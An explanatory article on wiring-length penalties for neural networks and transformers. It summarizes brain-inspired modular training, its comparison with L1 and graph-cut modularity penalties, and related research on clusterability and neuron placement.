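# Wiring-length penalties for transformers with neurons placed in space

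## What is a wiring-length penalty, and what does it act on in a transformer?

A wiring-length penalty is a term that researchers add to an artificial neural network's training loss. They give each neuron a position in an invented space, often a flat sheet, and penalize every connection by its strength multiplied by the distance between the two neurons it joins. For example, a connection of strength 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty if its neurons are 1 unit apart, and 3 if they are 6 units apart. If two such connections are equally useful to the network, the penalty favors weakening the long one and keeping the short one.

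Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, based a training method on this penalty and called it brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). From time to time, the method also swaps the positions of two neurons if that shortens the wiring. Most of their tests used very small networks that fitted formulas, classified points or did modular arithmetic. One test used a small transformer, but they left open whether the method would work at the size of a real language model.

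The wiring-length penalty is related to an older, simpler one, the L1 penalty. A network's connections are numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. The L1 penalty adds to the loss the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, multiplied by a constant λ. Shrinking any weight by a small amount therefore lowers the penalty by λ times that amount, however small the weight already is. A weight settles at a nonzero value only where shrinking it slightly would raise the original loss by as much as it lowers the penalty. The other weights drift to zero or close to it. A penalty on squared weights tends to leave many small weights instead, because its pull fades as a weight shrinks.

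Multiplying each term in the sum by the connection's length *d* changes that break-even rate to λ*d*. The last bit of weight on a connection 6 units long then has to improve the predictions six times as fast as the last bit on a connection 1 unit long. So the wiring-length penalty thins out a network much as L1 does, but acts most strongly on long connections. A tidy network might be tidy because of the thinning alone, so a fair test has to include a network trained with plain L1.

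### Why neurons in an ordinary network have no location

Suppose two neurons in the same middle layer of a network swap places, and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Every neuron in the next layer still receives the same numbers multiplied by the same weights, but in a different order. The order doesn't change the sum, so the network computes exactly what it did before. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. The number of equivalent orders grows from 6 for a layer of 3 neurons to about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for a layer of 32.

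Two networks from different training runs can therefore look unrelated weight by weight and still have much in common. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents three algorithms that reorder the hidden neurons of one network to match those of another before merging the two. With independently trained image classifiers, reordering one network kept the loss from rising anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights. The paper also gives a counterexample in which reordering is not enough, but its success with the classifiers would be hard to explain if a neuron's place in the list mattered.

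The usual penalties also ignore where neurons are. L1 sums the absolute weights, and the total is the same however the neurons are ordered, so neurons 7 and 8 are neighbours only in the computer's memory. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their penalty makes the training loss depend on neurons' positions, but the network's function still doesn't. If neuron A sits near its partners on the left of the sheet and neuron B near its partners on the right, swapping A and B while keeping their connections lengthens the wiring without changing any output.

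### The biological motive

Neurons in a brain have physical positions. A neuron sends signals to others along a fibre called an axon, and a longer axon takes up more volume, uses more energy and delays the signal more. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* explains that shorter wiring uses less energy partly because it has less membrane for the cell to charge. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed more than a century ago that neurons follow laws that conserve material, time and space.

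Brains do not quite minimize wire. Budd, Kovács and colleagues (2010), in *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation*, reconstructed 19 axons from the visual cortex of cats and computed the shortest tree that would reach the same contact points as each axon. The real axons had on average 14% excess wire in one class of cell and 24% in another. The extra wire seems to make signals arrive sooner. In one cell, a signal travelled 0.85 mm to a particular contact, while the shortest tree would have sent it on a 2.63 mm detour. Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks*, studied how branches meet in human and fruit-fly neurons, blood vessels, corals and plants. Minimizing length requires branches to meet at 120 degrees, but the angles did not cluster there in any of these networks. Minimizing surface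 area fitted the networks much better.

The artificial penalty also differs from biology by treating each connection separately, as though a private wire ran from every sender to every receiver, whereas a real axon has a shared trunk that serves thousands of contacts. Budd and colleagues also computed the private-wire layout for their cells, and it needed around 40 to 50 times as much wire as the real axons. The brain is therefore a fairly loose inspiration for the penalty, and we cannot tell from the comparison whether the penalty helps a transformer.

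### Modules, and why people want them

Liu and colleagues hope the penalty will produce modules, which are groups of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. Many real networks fall between neatly divided and fully entangled, so researchers often measure how divided a network is with a score, Q, which compares the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance.

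Modules would make a network easier to read, because someone could study one group of neurons at a time and follow only a few connections in and out of it. Liu and colleagues want the groups to be visible to the naked eye in a drawing of the network. Modules would also make a network easier to alter. If French translation depended on one group of neurons that served no other ability, an engineer could retrain or delete that group and expect the other abilities to survive. In an entangled network, the same weights serve many abilities, so deleting them to remove one ability unintentionally damages others.

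In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether penalizing connections is enough to produce modules. They evolved tiny simulated networks to recognize patterns on the two halves of an eight-pixel retina, selecting them either for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and a small sum of squared connection lengths. Adding the length penalty raised the median modularity score, Q, from 0.18 to 0.42. Networks evolved with the penalty adapted to a related task in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those evolved without it. Penalizing only the number of connections gave similar results, so the experiment is better evidence for penalizing connections than for penalizing their length.

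The task splits naturally into a left half and a right half, but the left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in only 56% of the runs with a connection cost, and in none without it. A network's modules may therefore not match the parts of its task, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to delete abilities one by one. Jacobs and Jordan's *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992) had earlier found more modularity under a preference for short connections, using networks that learned instead of evolving, which is closer to ordinary training. But Clune and colleagues point out that a later study with other learning algorithms failed to reproduce the result.

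### The parts of a transformer

All the networks in those evolutionary experiments had plain layers, one after another, so it is obvious what to count as a neuron or a connection. This is less obvious in a transformer.

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding, a table of weights, turns each token into a list of numbers, and this list is the start of the token's residual stream. Each number in the list is one residual dimension. Liu and colleagues used 32 dimensions, while large language models have thousands. The stream then passes through a series of blocks, each of which computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. At the end, another table of weights, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

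Each block has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and it consists of several heads that work side by side. A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices each turn a token's residual stream into a shorter list, whose entries are the head dimensions. The head multiplies one token's query with another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products; a large total means that the first token should take in much from the second. In symbols, if *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *d* is the number of head dimensions and *W* is the output matrix, the head adds

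softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V W*

to the stream. The softmax function turns each token's totals into positive shares that sum to one. The output matrix carries the mixture of values back into the residual dimensions.

The other part of the block is a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which processes each token separately. One matrix maps the residual dimensions to a set of hidden units, the MLP neurons. Each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function to its input, and a second matrix maps the results back to the stream. Most transformers also normalize the stream before each part, rescaling a token's numbers to a standard average and spread. Liu and colleagues removed this step from their transformer because they believe it works against sparsity.

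For the wiring-length penalty, every residual dimension, head dimension and MLP neuron counts as a neuron with a place of its own. Liu and colleagues apply the charge to any matrix of trainable weights that multiplies a vector:

| Weights | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | input units | residual dimensions |
| Query, key and value matrices | residual dimensions | head dimensions |
| Output matrix | head dimensions (values) | residual dimensions |
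| First MLP matrix | residual dimensions | MLP neurons |
| Second MLP matrix | MLP neurons | residual dimensions |
| Unembedding | residual dimensions | output units |

The product of queries and keys costs nothing, and neither does the softmax, since they contain no trainable weights.

Transformers also have permutation symmetry, but the allowed reorderings differ between parts. MLP neurons can take any order, as in a plain network. Whole heads can swap places because the layer adds up their outputs. Within a head, each query dimension must move with the key dimension it multiplies, and each value dimension must move with its row of the output matrix. For two heads with four dimensions each, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 possible arrangements. This is the product of 24 orders for the query and key dimensions of each head, 24 orders for the value dimensions of each head,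 and 2 orders for the heads themselves. In the paper's numerical check, moving a single dimension from one head to the other changed what the layer computed.

The order of the residual dimensions is the most constrained, because every block takes its input from the same stream and adds its output to it, so all the blocks must share one order. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that normalization in a standard block still allows these dimensions to be reordered. The order of the stream also doesn't constrain the order of the MLP neurons. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), each MLP neuron's activity stays exactly the same when the residual dimensions and their weights are reordered.

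### Three meanings of "local"

Liu and colleagues say that their penalty encourages locality, meaning that strongly connected neurons lie near each other in the invented space. The word has other meanings in transformer research. In work on attention, it usually means that a token takes in information mainly from nearby tokens in the text. In work on what models know, a fact is local if it depends on only a few weights or neurons. The "knowledge neurons" that some methods identify are local in this last sense. Their index numbers are arbitrary, because a copy of the model with its MLP neurons in a different order has the same neuron under another number.

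The three meanings are distinct. Shuffling the neurons of a trained transformer, within the limits of its symmetries, may make its wiring several times longer, but each token still takes in exactly as much from every other token, and a fact that depended on twelve weights still depends on twelve. A wiring-length penalty acts on the length of the wiring and has no term for distance in the text. The same weights serve every token position, so the penalty is the same whether a head attends one token back or a thousand. The penalty could well concentrate facts in fewer weights, since it removes weights as L1 does, but plain L1 might concentrate them just as much without giving any neuron a position.

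## How does brain-inspired modular training work?

The method is simplest in a fully connected network, where every neuron has a connection to every neuron in the next layer. Liu and colleagues lay such a network out on a flat sheet. Each layer becomes a row of evenly spaced neurons, and neighbouring rows lie a distance *y*∗ apart. A neuron's sideways position *x* runs from 0 at the left edge of the sheet to 1 at the right edge, and the sheet is *A* units wide. A connection from a neuron at *x*₁ to one at *x*₂ in the next row then has the length

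*d* = *A*|*x*₁ − *x*₂| + *y*∗

This is distance as on a street grid, the sideways distance plus the vertical distance. (The preprint by Liu and colleagues multiplies the sideways part by *A* twice, apparently by mistake, and the journal version does so once.) Straight-line distance would also work, but small sideways steps would add very little to it. With *A* = 2 and *y*∗ = 0.5, a vertical connection is 0.5 units long by either measure, and one that also moves a tenth of the way across the sheet is 0.7 units long on the grid and 0.54 in a straight line.

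The training loss becomes

loss = prediction loss + λ(∑ *d*|*w*| + ∑ *y*∗|*b*|)

The first sum runs over all the weights *w*. The second runs over the biases *b*, constants that the neurons add to their inputs, and penalizes each bias like a connection of the shortest possible length. With the same *A* and *y*∗, a weight of 0.3 adds 0.15 to the first sum if its connection runs straight down and 0.75 if it crosses the full width of the sheet.

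The penalty per unit of weight is 1 + *A*/*y*∗ times as large for the longest connection as for the shortest, which is 5 times in this example. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to fit formulas, they kept *A* at 2 but set *y*∗ to 0.1, which raised the ratio to 21. Doubling both *A* and *y*∗ while halving λ does not change the loss, so only the ratio and the overall strength of the penalty need to be chosen.

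Setting *A* to 0 makes all connections equally long, which turns the penalty into plain L1 but also weakens it. Two random points on a row are on average a third of its width apart, so with *A* = 2 and *y*∗ = 0.1 the penalty averages about 0.77 per unit of weight, compared with 0.1 when *A* = 0. A network trained with *A* = 0 and the same λ would therefore end up less sparse as well as less local, so isolating the effect of length requires a higher λ.

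### How the swaps work

Training by small weight changes can leave a neuron in the wrong place. Suppose a useful neuron has formed at the left edge of its row, and the neurons it connects to are on the right. An idle neuron on the right could take over its role, but the idle neuron's weights and bias are all close to zero. Increasing its incoming weights doesn't improve the predictions while its outgoing weights are zero, and increasing its outgoing weights doesn't improve them while it has no input. The penalty pulls both sets of weights back toward zero, so the long connections stay even though an arrangement with a lower penalty exists.

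Swapping two neurons in the same layer can shorten the wiring in a single step. Every *S* training steps, the method goes through the network layer by layer and scores each neuron by summing the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights. It selects the *k* neurons with the highest scores, since these account for most of the wiring. For each of them, it calculates how the total wiring length would change if the neuron swapped places with each other neuron in its layer, then makes the swap that shortens the wiring most, if any swap shortens it.

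For example, two neurons sit at opposite edges of a row, and each has one connection of weight 0.8 to a neuron at the far edge of the next row. With *A* = 2 and *y*∗ = 0.5, each connection is 2.5 units long, and their total penalty is 4.0. Swapping the two neurons along with their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but both connections now run straight down and the penalty falls to 0.8.

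Trying every possible order of a layer would take far too long. With *k* = 6, the method tries only 6 × 31 = 186 swaps in a layer of 32 neurons. For *L* layers of *n* neurons, the number of swaps tried grows as *nkL*, and each requires a sum over the weights attached to the two neurons. Liu and colleagues used *k* = 6 for formulas and a simple point-classification task, and *k* = 30 for their other main tasks. They used *S* = 200 throughout, so a run of 20,000 training steps included about 100 rounds of swaps.

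Input and output neurons can usually swap places too, so variables that belong together in a formula can move next to each other. For images of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues turned swaps off for the input pixels because their arrangement is already meaningful. They left swaps on for the ten outputs, and the outputs for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other.

Each swap exchanges neurons within a single layer, so swapping can miss improvements that require changing several layers at once. For example, two separate chains of neurons might run down through six rows, with the first chain on the left in the top three rows and on the right in the bottom three, so that the chains cross in the middle. Swapping their positions in all three bottom rows would remove the crossing. But a swap in row 4 alone only moves it from between rows 3 and 4 to between rows 4 and 5, which shortens the wiring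 only if the connections there are weaker. The crossing can get stuck wherever the connections directly above and below it are at least as strong as those at the crossing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping cannot fix global problems of this kind.

### How strong the penalty is, and when

Liu and colleagues vary λ during training. For formulas, λ was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. For modular addition, they used the same pattern with values 100 times as large (0.1, then 1, then 0.1), though the values are hard to compare between tasks because the prediction loss is on a different scale. The pattern is probably meant to let the network learn the task first, then thin it out, then let the remaining weights recover. An L1-type penalty keeps even a useful weight somewhat smaller than the value that would predict best, and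 weakening the penalty at the end reduces that error. For digit images, λ rose in four stages from 0.001 to 0.3, with no recovery period.

The course of training is easiest to see in the Two Moons task, in which a network has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network mainly learned to fit the data and lost only a few connections. From then until about step 3,000, it lost some of its connections to both outputs, one for each class. It then lost all the connections to one output. This was possible because the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outputs. At the end, 6 hidden neurons were still in use, and accuracy was 100%.

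### What the length term adds to plain L1

Liu and colleagues tested the method's components on a small regression problem. A network with two hidden layers had to compute *x*₁*x*₄ + *x*₂*x*₃ and *x*₁*x*₄ − *x*₂*x*₃ from four inputs. They trained it with no penalty, with L1, with L1 and the length term, with L1 and swaps, and with L1, the length term and swaps together. The full method gave the simplest drawing of the network, with two clear parallel modules. Its test error was somewhat higher than with no penalty and lower than with L1 alone. Adding only the length term or only the swaps to L1 gave drawings that they judged by eye to be reasonably interpretable.

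Training with L1 and swaps but no length term produces essentially an ordinary L1 network with its neurons in a tidier order. A swap changes neither the network's function nor the sum of its absolute weights, so training goes on much as if the swap had not happened. The network's drawing may be easier to read, but the number of connections within and between groups is the same. The length term, by contrast, affects which weights survive.

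A pruning test on the same problem fits this reasoning. Liu and colleagues set the weights and biases smallest in magnitude to zero in each trained network and recorded the test error as they removed more. At a given number of remaining parameters, networks trained with the full method or with L1 plus the length term had the lowest errors. Both did better than L1 alone, a standard choice for pruning. The test covered only one toy problem, and they left a full study of pruning for later.

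For the other tasks, Liu and colleagues give the modularity score *Q* under no penalty, L1 and the full method, averaged over five random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a network's initial weights):

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | 0.207 ± 0.025 | 0.512 ± 0.042 | 0.581 ± 0.042 |
| Formulas with shared parts | 0.151 ± 0.015 | 0.456 ± 0.035 | 0.543 ± 0.063 |
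| Formula with an intermediate step | 0.145 ± 0.023 | 0.328 ± 0.027 | 0.392 ± 0.021 |
| Two Moons | 0.291 ± 0.032 | 0.289 ± 0.016 | 0.338 ± 0.039 |
| Modular addition | 0.194 ± 0.028 | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.535 ± 0.027 |
| Combining permutations | 0.129 ± 0.012 | 0.371 ± 0.031 | 0.634 ± 0.043 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.073 ± 0.005 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.238 ± 0.021 |

BIMT has the highest average on every task, but plain L1 produces between 71% and 82% of the rise on the formulas and modular addition. On the first formula, the gap between L1 and BIMT is about 1.6 times the spread between seeds. The length term matters more for permutations, where L1 produces about half of the rise, and for digits, where it produces about a sixth.

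Accuracy barely changed on the classification tasks. All three kinds of network reached 100% on Two Moons, modular addition and permutations, and accuracy on digits went from 98.5% with no penalty to 98.2% with BIMT. Performance fell more on the formulas. With BIMT, the error was about 7 times as high on the formulas with shared parts and about 11 times as high on the formula with an intermediate step. Liu and colleagues call the drop modest, and it is in absolute terms, because the typical error on that last formula was about 0.04 for a target that ranges from 0 to 2.8.

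### Formulas that come apart

The clearest example of a visible module is the formula with independent parts. The network receives four random numbers between −1 and 1 and has to compute

*y*₁ = *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and *y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³

The first output depends only on *x*₂ and *x*₄, and the second only on *x*₁ and *x*₃. After training with BIMT, the network had split into two parallel modules, one for each output, with no visible connection between them.

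Distance probably has little to do with the split itself. A connection that carries *x*₁ towards *y*₁ is useless at any length, so plain L1 also pushes it to zero, and the L1 networks scored 0.512 for modularity on this formula. Beyond what L1 does, the length penalty and swaps here mostly place the two modules side by side, where a reader can see them.

The surviving network is small enough to write down. Its neurons use the function σ(*x*) = *x*/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and from the weights Liu and colleagues worked out that the network squares a number roughly as

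*x*² ≈ 1.84σ(1.53*x*) − 1.33*x*

With these rounded coefficients, the result is 0.98 at *x* = 1 and 0.83 at *x* = −1, while the correct answer is 1 in both cases. So the network has learned a rough approximation of squaring that is good enough for its training data, and we can see from its wiring how the approximation works.

In the other two formula tasks, the modules were less separate, but the drawings were still informative. One network had to output *x*₁², *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃². Only three neurons in its second hidden layer remained active, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. Another network computed the distance √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²). Only one neuron remained active in one of its layers, and its activity closely followed the quantity under the root.

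A tidy drawing can also suggest too simple an explanation of how a network works. When a network learned to combine permutations of four objects, nine numbers in its embeddings remained active. Mathematicians can represent each of these permutations by a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries. Liu and colleagues first present this match as exact agreement with theory. They then checked whether the nine learned numbers were a linear recoding of such a matrix. The best recoding they could find left 56% of the squared size of the embeddings unexplained, and the search gave the same result from all 100 random starting points. They suspect that the network combines several representations, but they haven't shown which.

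### How much depends on the starting point and the space

Two runs of BIMT on the same task can give different drawings. Liu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, then repeated the run after adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the initial weights. Most modules kept their positions, but the wiring between the second layer and the output changed considerably. Different random seeds produced even more variety. Most of the networks still had the same overall tree shape with an odd number of modules, and Liu and colleagues think this common structure may be enough for interpretation. They guess that training has many branching points where a tiny difference determines how the network develops. Telling which features of a drawing belong to the task therefore requires comparing it with other runs.

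Researchers must also choose the space, since the formula a network learns doesn't determine whether its neurons should lie on a sheet, in a box or on a ring. For digit images, Liu and colleagues arranged each layer as a two-dimensional grid, so that the network occupied three dimensions and pixels kept their neighbours from the image. They list the need to choose as a limitation, because a good choice may require knowledge of the task. The choice could be an advantage on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nervous systems and whose wires have real lengths.

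### Fixed places instead of swaps

A simpler design gives each neuron a fixed position before training. No neuron has a function at that point, so all positions are equally good, and training can assign functions in a way that keeps the wiring short. But an early assignment may turn out badly, and there are no swaps to correct it.

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, tried this with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and whose hidden neurons send signals to one another. They placed 131 hidden neurons at random points on a circle and kept fewer than 10% of the possible connections among them. Their penalty is again the sum of absolute weight times distance, multiplied by a constant η. During training, an algorithm also repeatedly drops some connections and adds the same number of new ones, favoring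 shorter connections in the penalized networks. The neurons themselves stay in place, whereas BIMT moves the neurons and keeps their connections.

Accuracy was higher with the wiring cost than without it across four types of recurrent network, three rewiring algorithms, and tasks with hand gestures, human activities and handwritten digits. In some cases it was also higher than with plain L1 or penalties on squared weights. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' penalized networks generally predicted slightly worse or no better. One reason for the difference may be that the recurrent networks were sparse to begin with, so the penalty affected only which connections were kept and how strong they were. Zhang and colleagues suggest that geometry makes the search easier by ruling out many equivalent arrangements. However, their method changes both the loss and the odds of a new connection, so the penalty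 may not account for all of the gain over the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty strength η from 0.00001 to 0.01 in networks that recognized human activities. Accuracy sometimes rose at first, then stayed level and finally fell. Modularity rose, peaked near the range of η with the best accuracy, and declined when the penalty became too strong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the modules had separate functions. In one network with 1,500 connections, a standard algorithm found four groups of neurons. They removed one group at a time and measured how well the network still recognized each kind of activity. Over ten runs, the damage was more uneven in networks trained with the wiring penalty, where removing a group affected some activities much more than others. The difference was statistically significant for all three rewiring algorithms. This is evidence that the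 modules specialize, but it falls well short of showing that each module handles one activity.

Fixed positions, unlike BIMT's slots, can be used to copy the layout of neurons in a real animal. Zhang and colleagues placed neurons at the recorded positions of 279 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and 177 in the larva of a sea squirt, and trained the networks to recognize human activities. With a moderate penalty η, the lengths of the learned connections were distributed much as in the animals, and accuracy stayed high. With a weak penalty the connections were too long, and with a very strong one both the match and the accuracy got worse.

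### Why freely moving neurons would collapse

If training adjusted the positions directly, along with the weights, it would pull the neurons together, because an ordinary network's predictions do not depend on where its neurons are. Moving every neuron halfway towards the centre leaves the prediction loss unchanged and halves all the distances between them. Repeating the move halves them again, so the penalty is lowest when all the neurons are at one point. On BIMT's sheet, where the rows stay *y*∗ apart, each row would shrink to a single point and every connection would have length *y*∗. The penalty would then be plain L1, as if *A* were 0.

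Swaps avoid this because they only reassign a fixed set of positions. A neuron can move closer to the neurons it connects to only if another neuron takes its old position. A rule that keeps neurons from crowding together could also prevent the problem, as the volume of cells does in a brain.

Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, prevented the collapse by making distance useful. They worked with spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, and set each pulse's delay equal to the distance it travels. Timing affects the output of these networks, so moving two neurons apart can improve predictions. Training can then compute how the prediction loss would change if each neuron moved slightly, and adjust the positions together with the weights. With 128 hidden neurons on a plane, this means learning 256 coordinates, whereas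 learning a separate delay for every pair would take 16,384 numbers. Accuracy was similar to that of networks with separately learned delays.

Mészáros and colleagues compared three kinds of network on spoken digit recognition: one with free delays and an L1 penalty, one with learned positions and an L1 penalty, and one with learned positions and a penalty scaled by distance. They divided the distances by their average before applying the scaled penalty, which kept its overall strength comparable to L1. The scaled penalty changed only the weights, so it never pulled the neurons together.

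Over 20 random seeds, modularity rose steadily with penalty strength only in the networks with the distance-scaled penalty. In the other two kinds, it peaked at a weaker setting. The distance-scaled penalty also gave the most efficient wiring, with the strongest connections tending to be the shortest. But accuracy fell as the penalties grew, and plain L1 produced more clustering, a measure of how often three neurons are all connected to one another. At the strongest setting, removing every recurrent connection from the two kinds of network with plain L1 did not reduce their accuracy. Their modularity at that setting therefore describes connections that no longer affected performance, which makes the steady rise with the distance-scaled penalty look somewhat more impressive than it is.

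Even without any penalty, making distance matter for timing apparently made networks rely more on short connections. When Mészáros and colleagues removed the longest 5% to 30% of the connections, accuracy fell less in networks with learned positions than in networks with free delays. Removing the weakest connections, or random ones, produced no such difference.

An ordinary transformer has no such delays, so moving two of its neurons apart can never improve its predictions. To stop a wiring-length penalty from pulling the neurons together, it needs fixed neuron positions, training that only swaps neurons between positions, or some rule against crowding.

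## How does it differ from penalizing graph cuts?

A wiring-length penalty encourages modules indirectly, by penalizing long connections. Penalizing graph cuts is more direct. This method divides the neurons into groups and penalizes the connections between groups, so the neurons don't need positions.

For this purpose, researchers treat the network as a weighted graph. Each neuron is a node, and each connection of weight *w* is an edge of strength |*w*|, so signs and biases drop out. The cut of a group is the total strength of the edges that leave it. The cut alone is a poor target, because the smallest one often just separates a single weakly connected neuron from everything else. The normalized cut, or n-cut, therefore divides each group's cut by its volume:

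n-cut = ∑ cut(group) / volume(group)

The sum runs over the groups. A group's volume is the sum of the total edge strength at each of its neurons, so an edge inside the group counts twice. With *k* groups, the n-cut ranges from 0, when no edges join different groups, to *k*, when every edge does. Dividing it by *k* gives the share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, averaged over the groups. A group of one neuron contributes 1, the most any group can, because all its edges lead outside.

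### How clusterable ordinary networks are

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues used the n-cut to test whether ordinary image classifiers already contain modules. Finding the best groups exactly is impractical for large graphs, so they used an approximation called spectral clustering. It computes *k* eigenvectors of the graph's normalized Laplacian matrix, which give each neuron *k* coordinates. A standard algorithm then groups neurons whose coordinates are close. They used 12 groups. Results were similar with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but with 2 the networks no longer looked clusterable.

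Twelve equal groups chosen at random would have an n-cut of about 11. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. Training on handwritten digits reduced it to 10.02, and pruning 90% of the weights reduced it to 8.88. It fell to 8.35 when the training also used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Even then, about 70% of an average group's connection strength led out of the group.

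Much of the drop comes from having fewer connections. Filan and colleagues showed this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix 50 times and clustering every shuffled copy. For the pruned networks without dropout, the shuffled copies had an average n-cut of 9.18. Each of the five trained networks had a slightly lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. They also trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. Pruning still lowered the n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34, about the same as for the shuffled copies. An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), also attributes the fall on random data to sparsity alone.

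Training with plain L1 didn't produce well-separated groups here. After pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled copies, strangely, averaged only 2.72. L1 probably left a few strong weights concentrated on the same neurons, and shuffling scattered them into nearly disconnected pieces.

### Training for small cuts

Training cannot easily lower the n-cut itself, because assigning neurons to groups is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient. Filan and colleagues penalized eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian instead. If the *k*th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the graph divides into *k* groups with little connection between them, and training can compute how each weight affects that eigenvalue. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using digit images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The results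 are averages over ten networks of each kind:

| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| No penalty, then pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Eigenvalue penalty and pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut with and without pruning. Without pruning, however, the penalized networks were less clusterable than their shuffled copies, so the sizes of their weights could account for the improvement. With pruning, seven of the ten penalized networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies, compared with four of the ten unpenalized ones, but accuracy fell by almost 4 percentage points.

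A method that needs less computation worked surprisingly well. Before training the larger digit networks, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags. They multiplied the starting weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which kept the average weight size unchanged. After the usual training, followed by pruning, the n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, and accuracy was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. The method had a much smaller effect on convolutional networks, which process images through small sliding filters.

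### Fixed groups, and results on transformers

Another option is to fix the groups and train the network to keep them apart. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, tried this on image classifiers. They trained each network for one pass through the data, found groups by spectral clustering and kept those groups for the rest of training. They reported that the groups specialized in different kinds of image. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, saying that some of their interpretations were incorrect and the techniques had not scaled well. The corrected work is Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, which also covers transformers.

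For each weight matrix, the 2025 paper defines clusterability as

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

and rewards the network for raising it. Most experiments used four equal groups of consecutive neurons. As with fixed positions, such an arbitrary choice is harmless when training starts from scratch. *C* is closely related to the n-cut. If it used absolute weights instead of squares, and all groups had the same volume, the n-cut of the matrix would be exactly *k*(1 − *C*).

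Golechha and colleagues first trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It solved the task completely with every matrix fully divided into groups, and the pattern in its embeddings suggested that it used the same method as an ordinary transformer. They then fine-tuned the MLP matrices of existing language models on Wikipedia text. In the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly available models, they used four groups, for which chance level is 0.25, and *C* rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the data. With eight groups, it rose from 0.12 to 0.95. They report these scores without the matching prediction losses, so it is unclear how much the change reduced Pythia's performance.

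Squaring the weights also makes a score of 0.97 suggest a more complete separation between groups than there is. Suppose all weights inside groups have one size and all weights between groups have another. The inside weights then need to be only about nine times as large to reach that score. Since three quarters of the possible connections run between groups, about a quarter of the total absolute weight would still be on those connections.

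Separating the groups did not make them specialize more. In image classifiers, some groups handled particular classes almost alone, but so did arbitrary groups in ordinary networks. In a version of Google's Gemma model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, hardly any group specialized in a category of question, and the modular version performed worse. The evidence from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, is hard to use because the paper describes the same results inconsistently. The main text says that only one or two of the modular version's four groups could solve most examples alone, while an appendix says that three often could.

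Golechha and colleagues found that modular training produced smaller circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that remains after removing every connection a particular task doesn't need. In the classifier for photographs, circuits from ordinary training had on average 61% more parameters than those from modular training. The penalized connections were a tiny share of all the parameters, so removing them cannot by itself explain the difference. They measured circuit size only in small image networks, because the pruning takes a lot of computation.

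### Wiring length as an average of cuts

Wiring length and graph cuts look like different quantities, but in one dimension the first is built out of the second. Place the neurons on a line, and let *c*(*t*) be the total strength of the connections that pass over the point *t*. This is the cut between all neurons to the left of *t* and all neurons to the right. A connection from *x*₁ to *x*₂ passes over every point between its ends, so it contributes |*w*| to *c*(*t*) along a stretch of length |*x*₁ − *x*₂|. Adding up its contributions gives |*w*||*x*₁ − *x*₂|, its wiring length. For the whole network,

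∑ |*w*||*x*₁ − *x*₂| = ∫ *c*(*t*) d*t*

On BIMT's sheet, where *x* runs from 0 to 1, the integral is the average cut over all vertical lines through the network. The penalty on the weights is therefore *A* times this average cut plus *y*∗ times the plain L1 sum.

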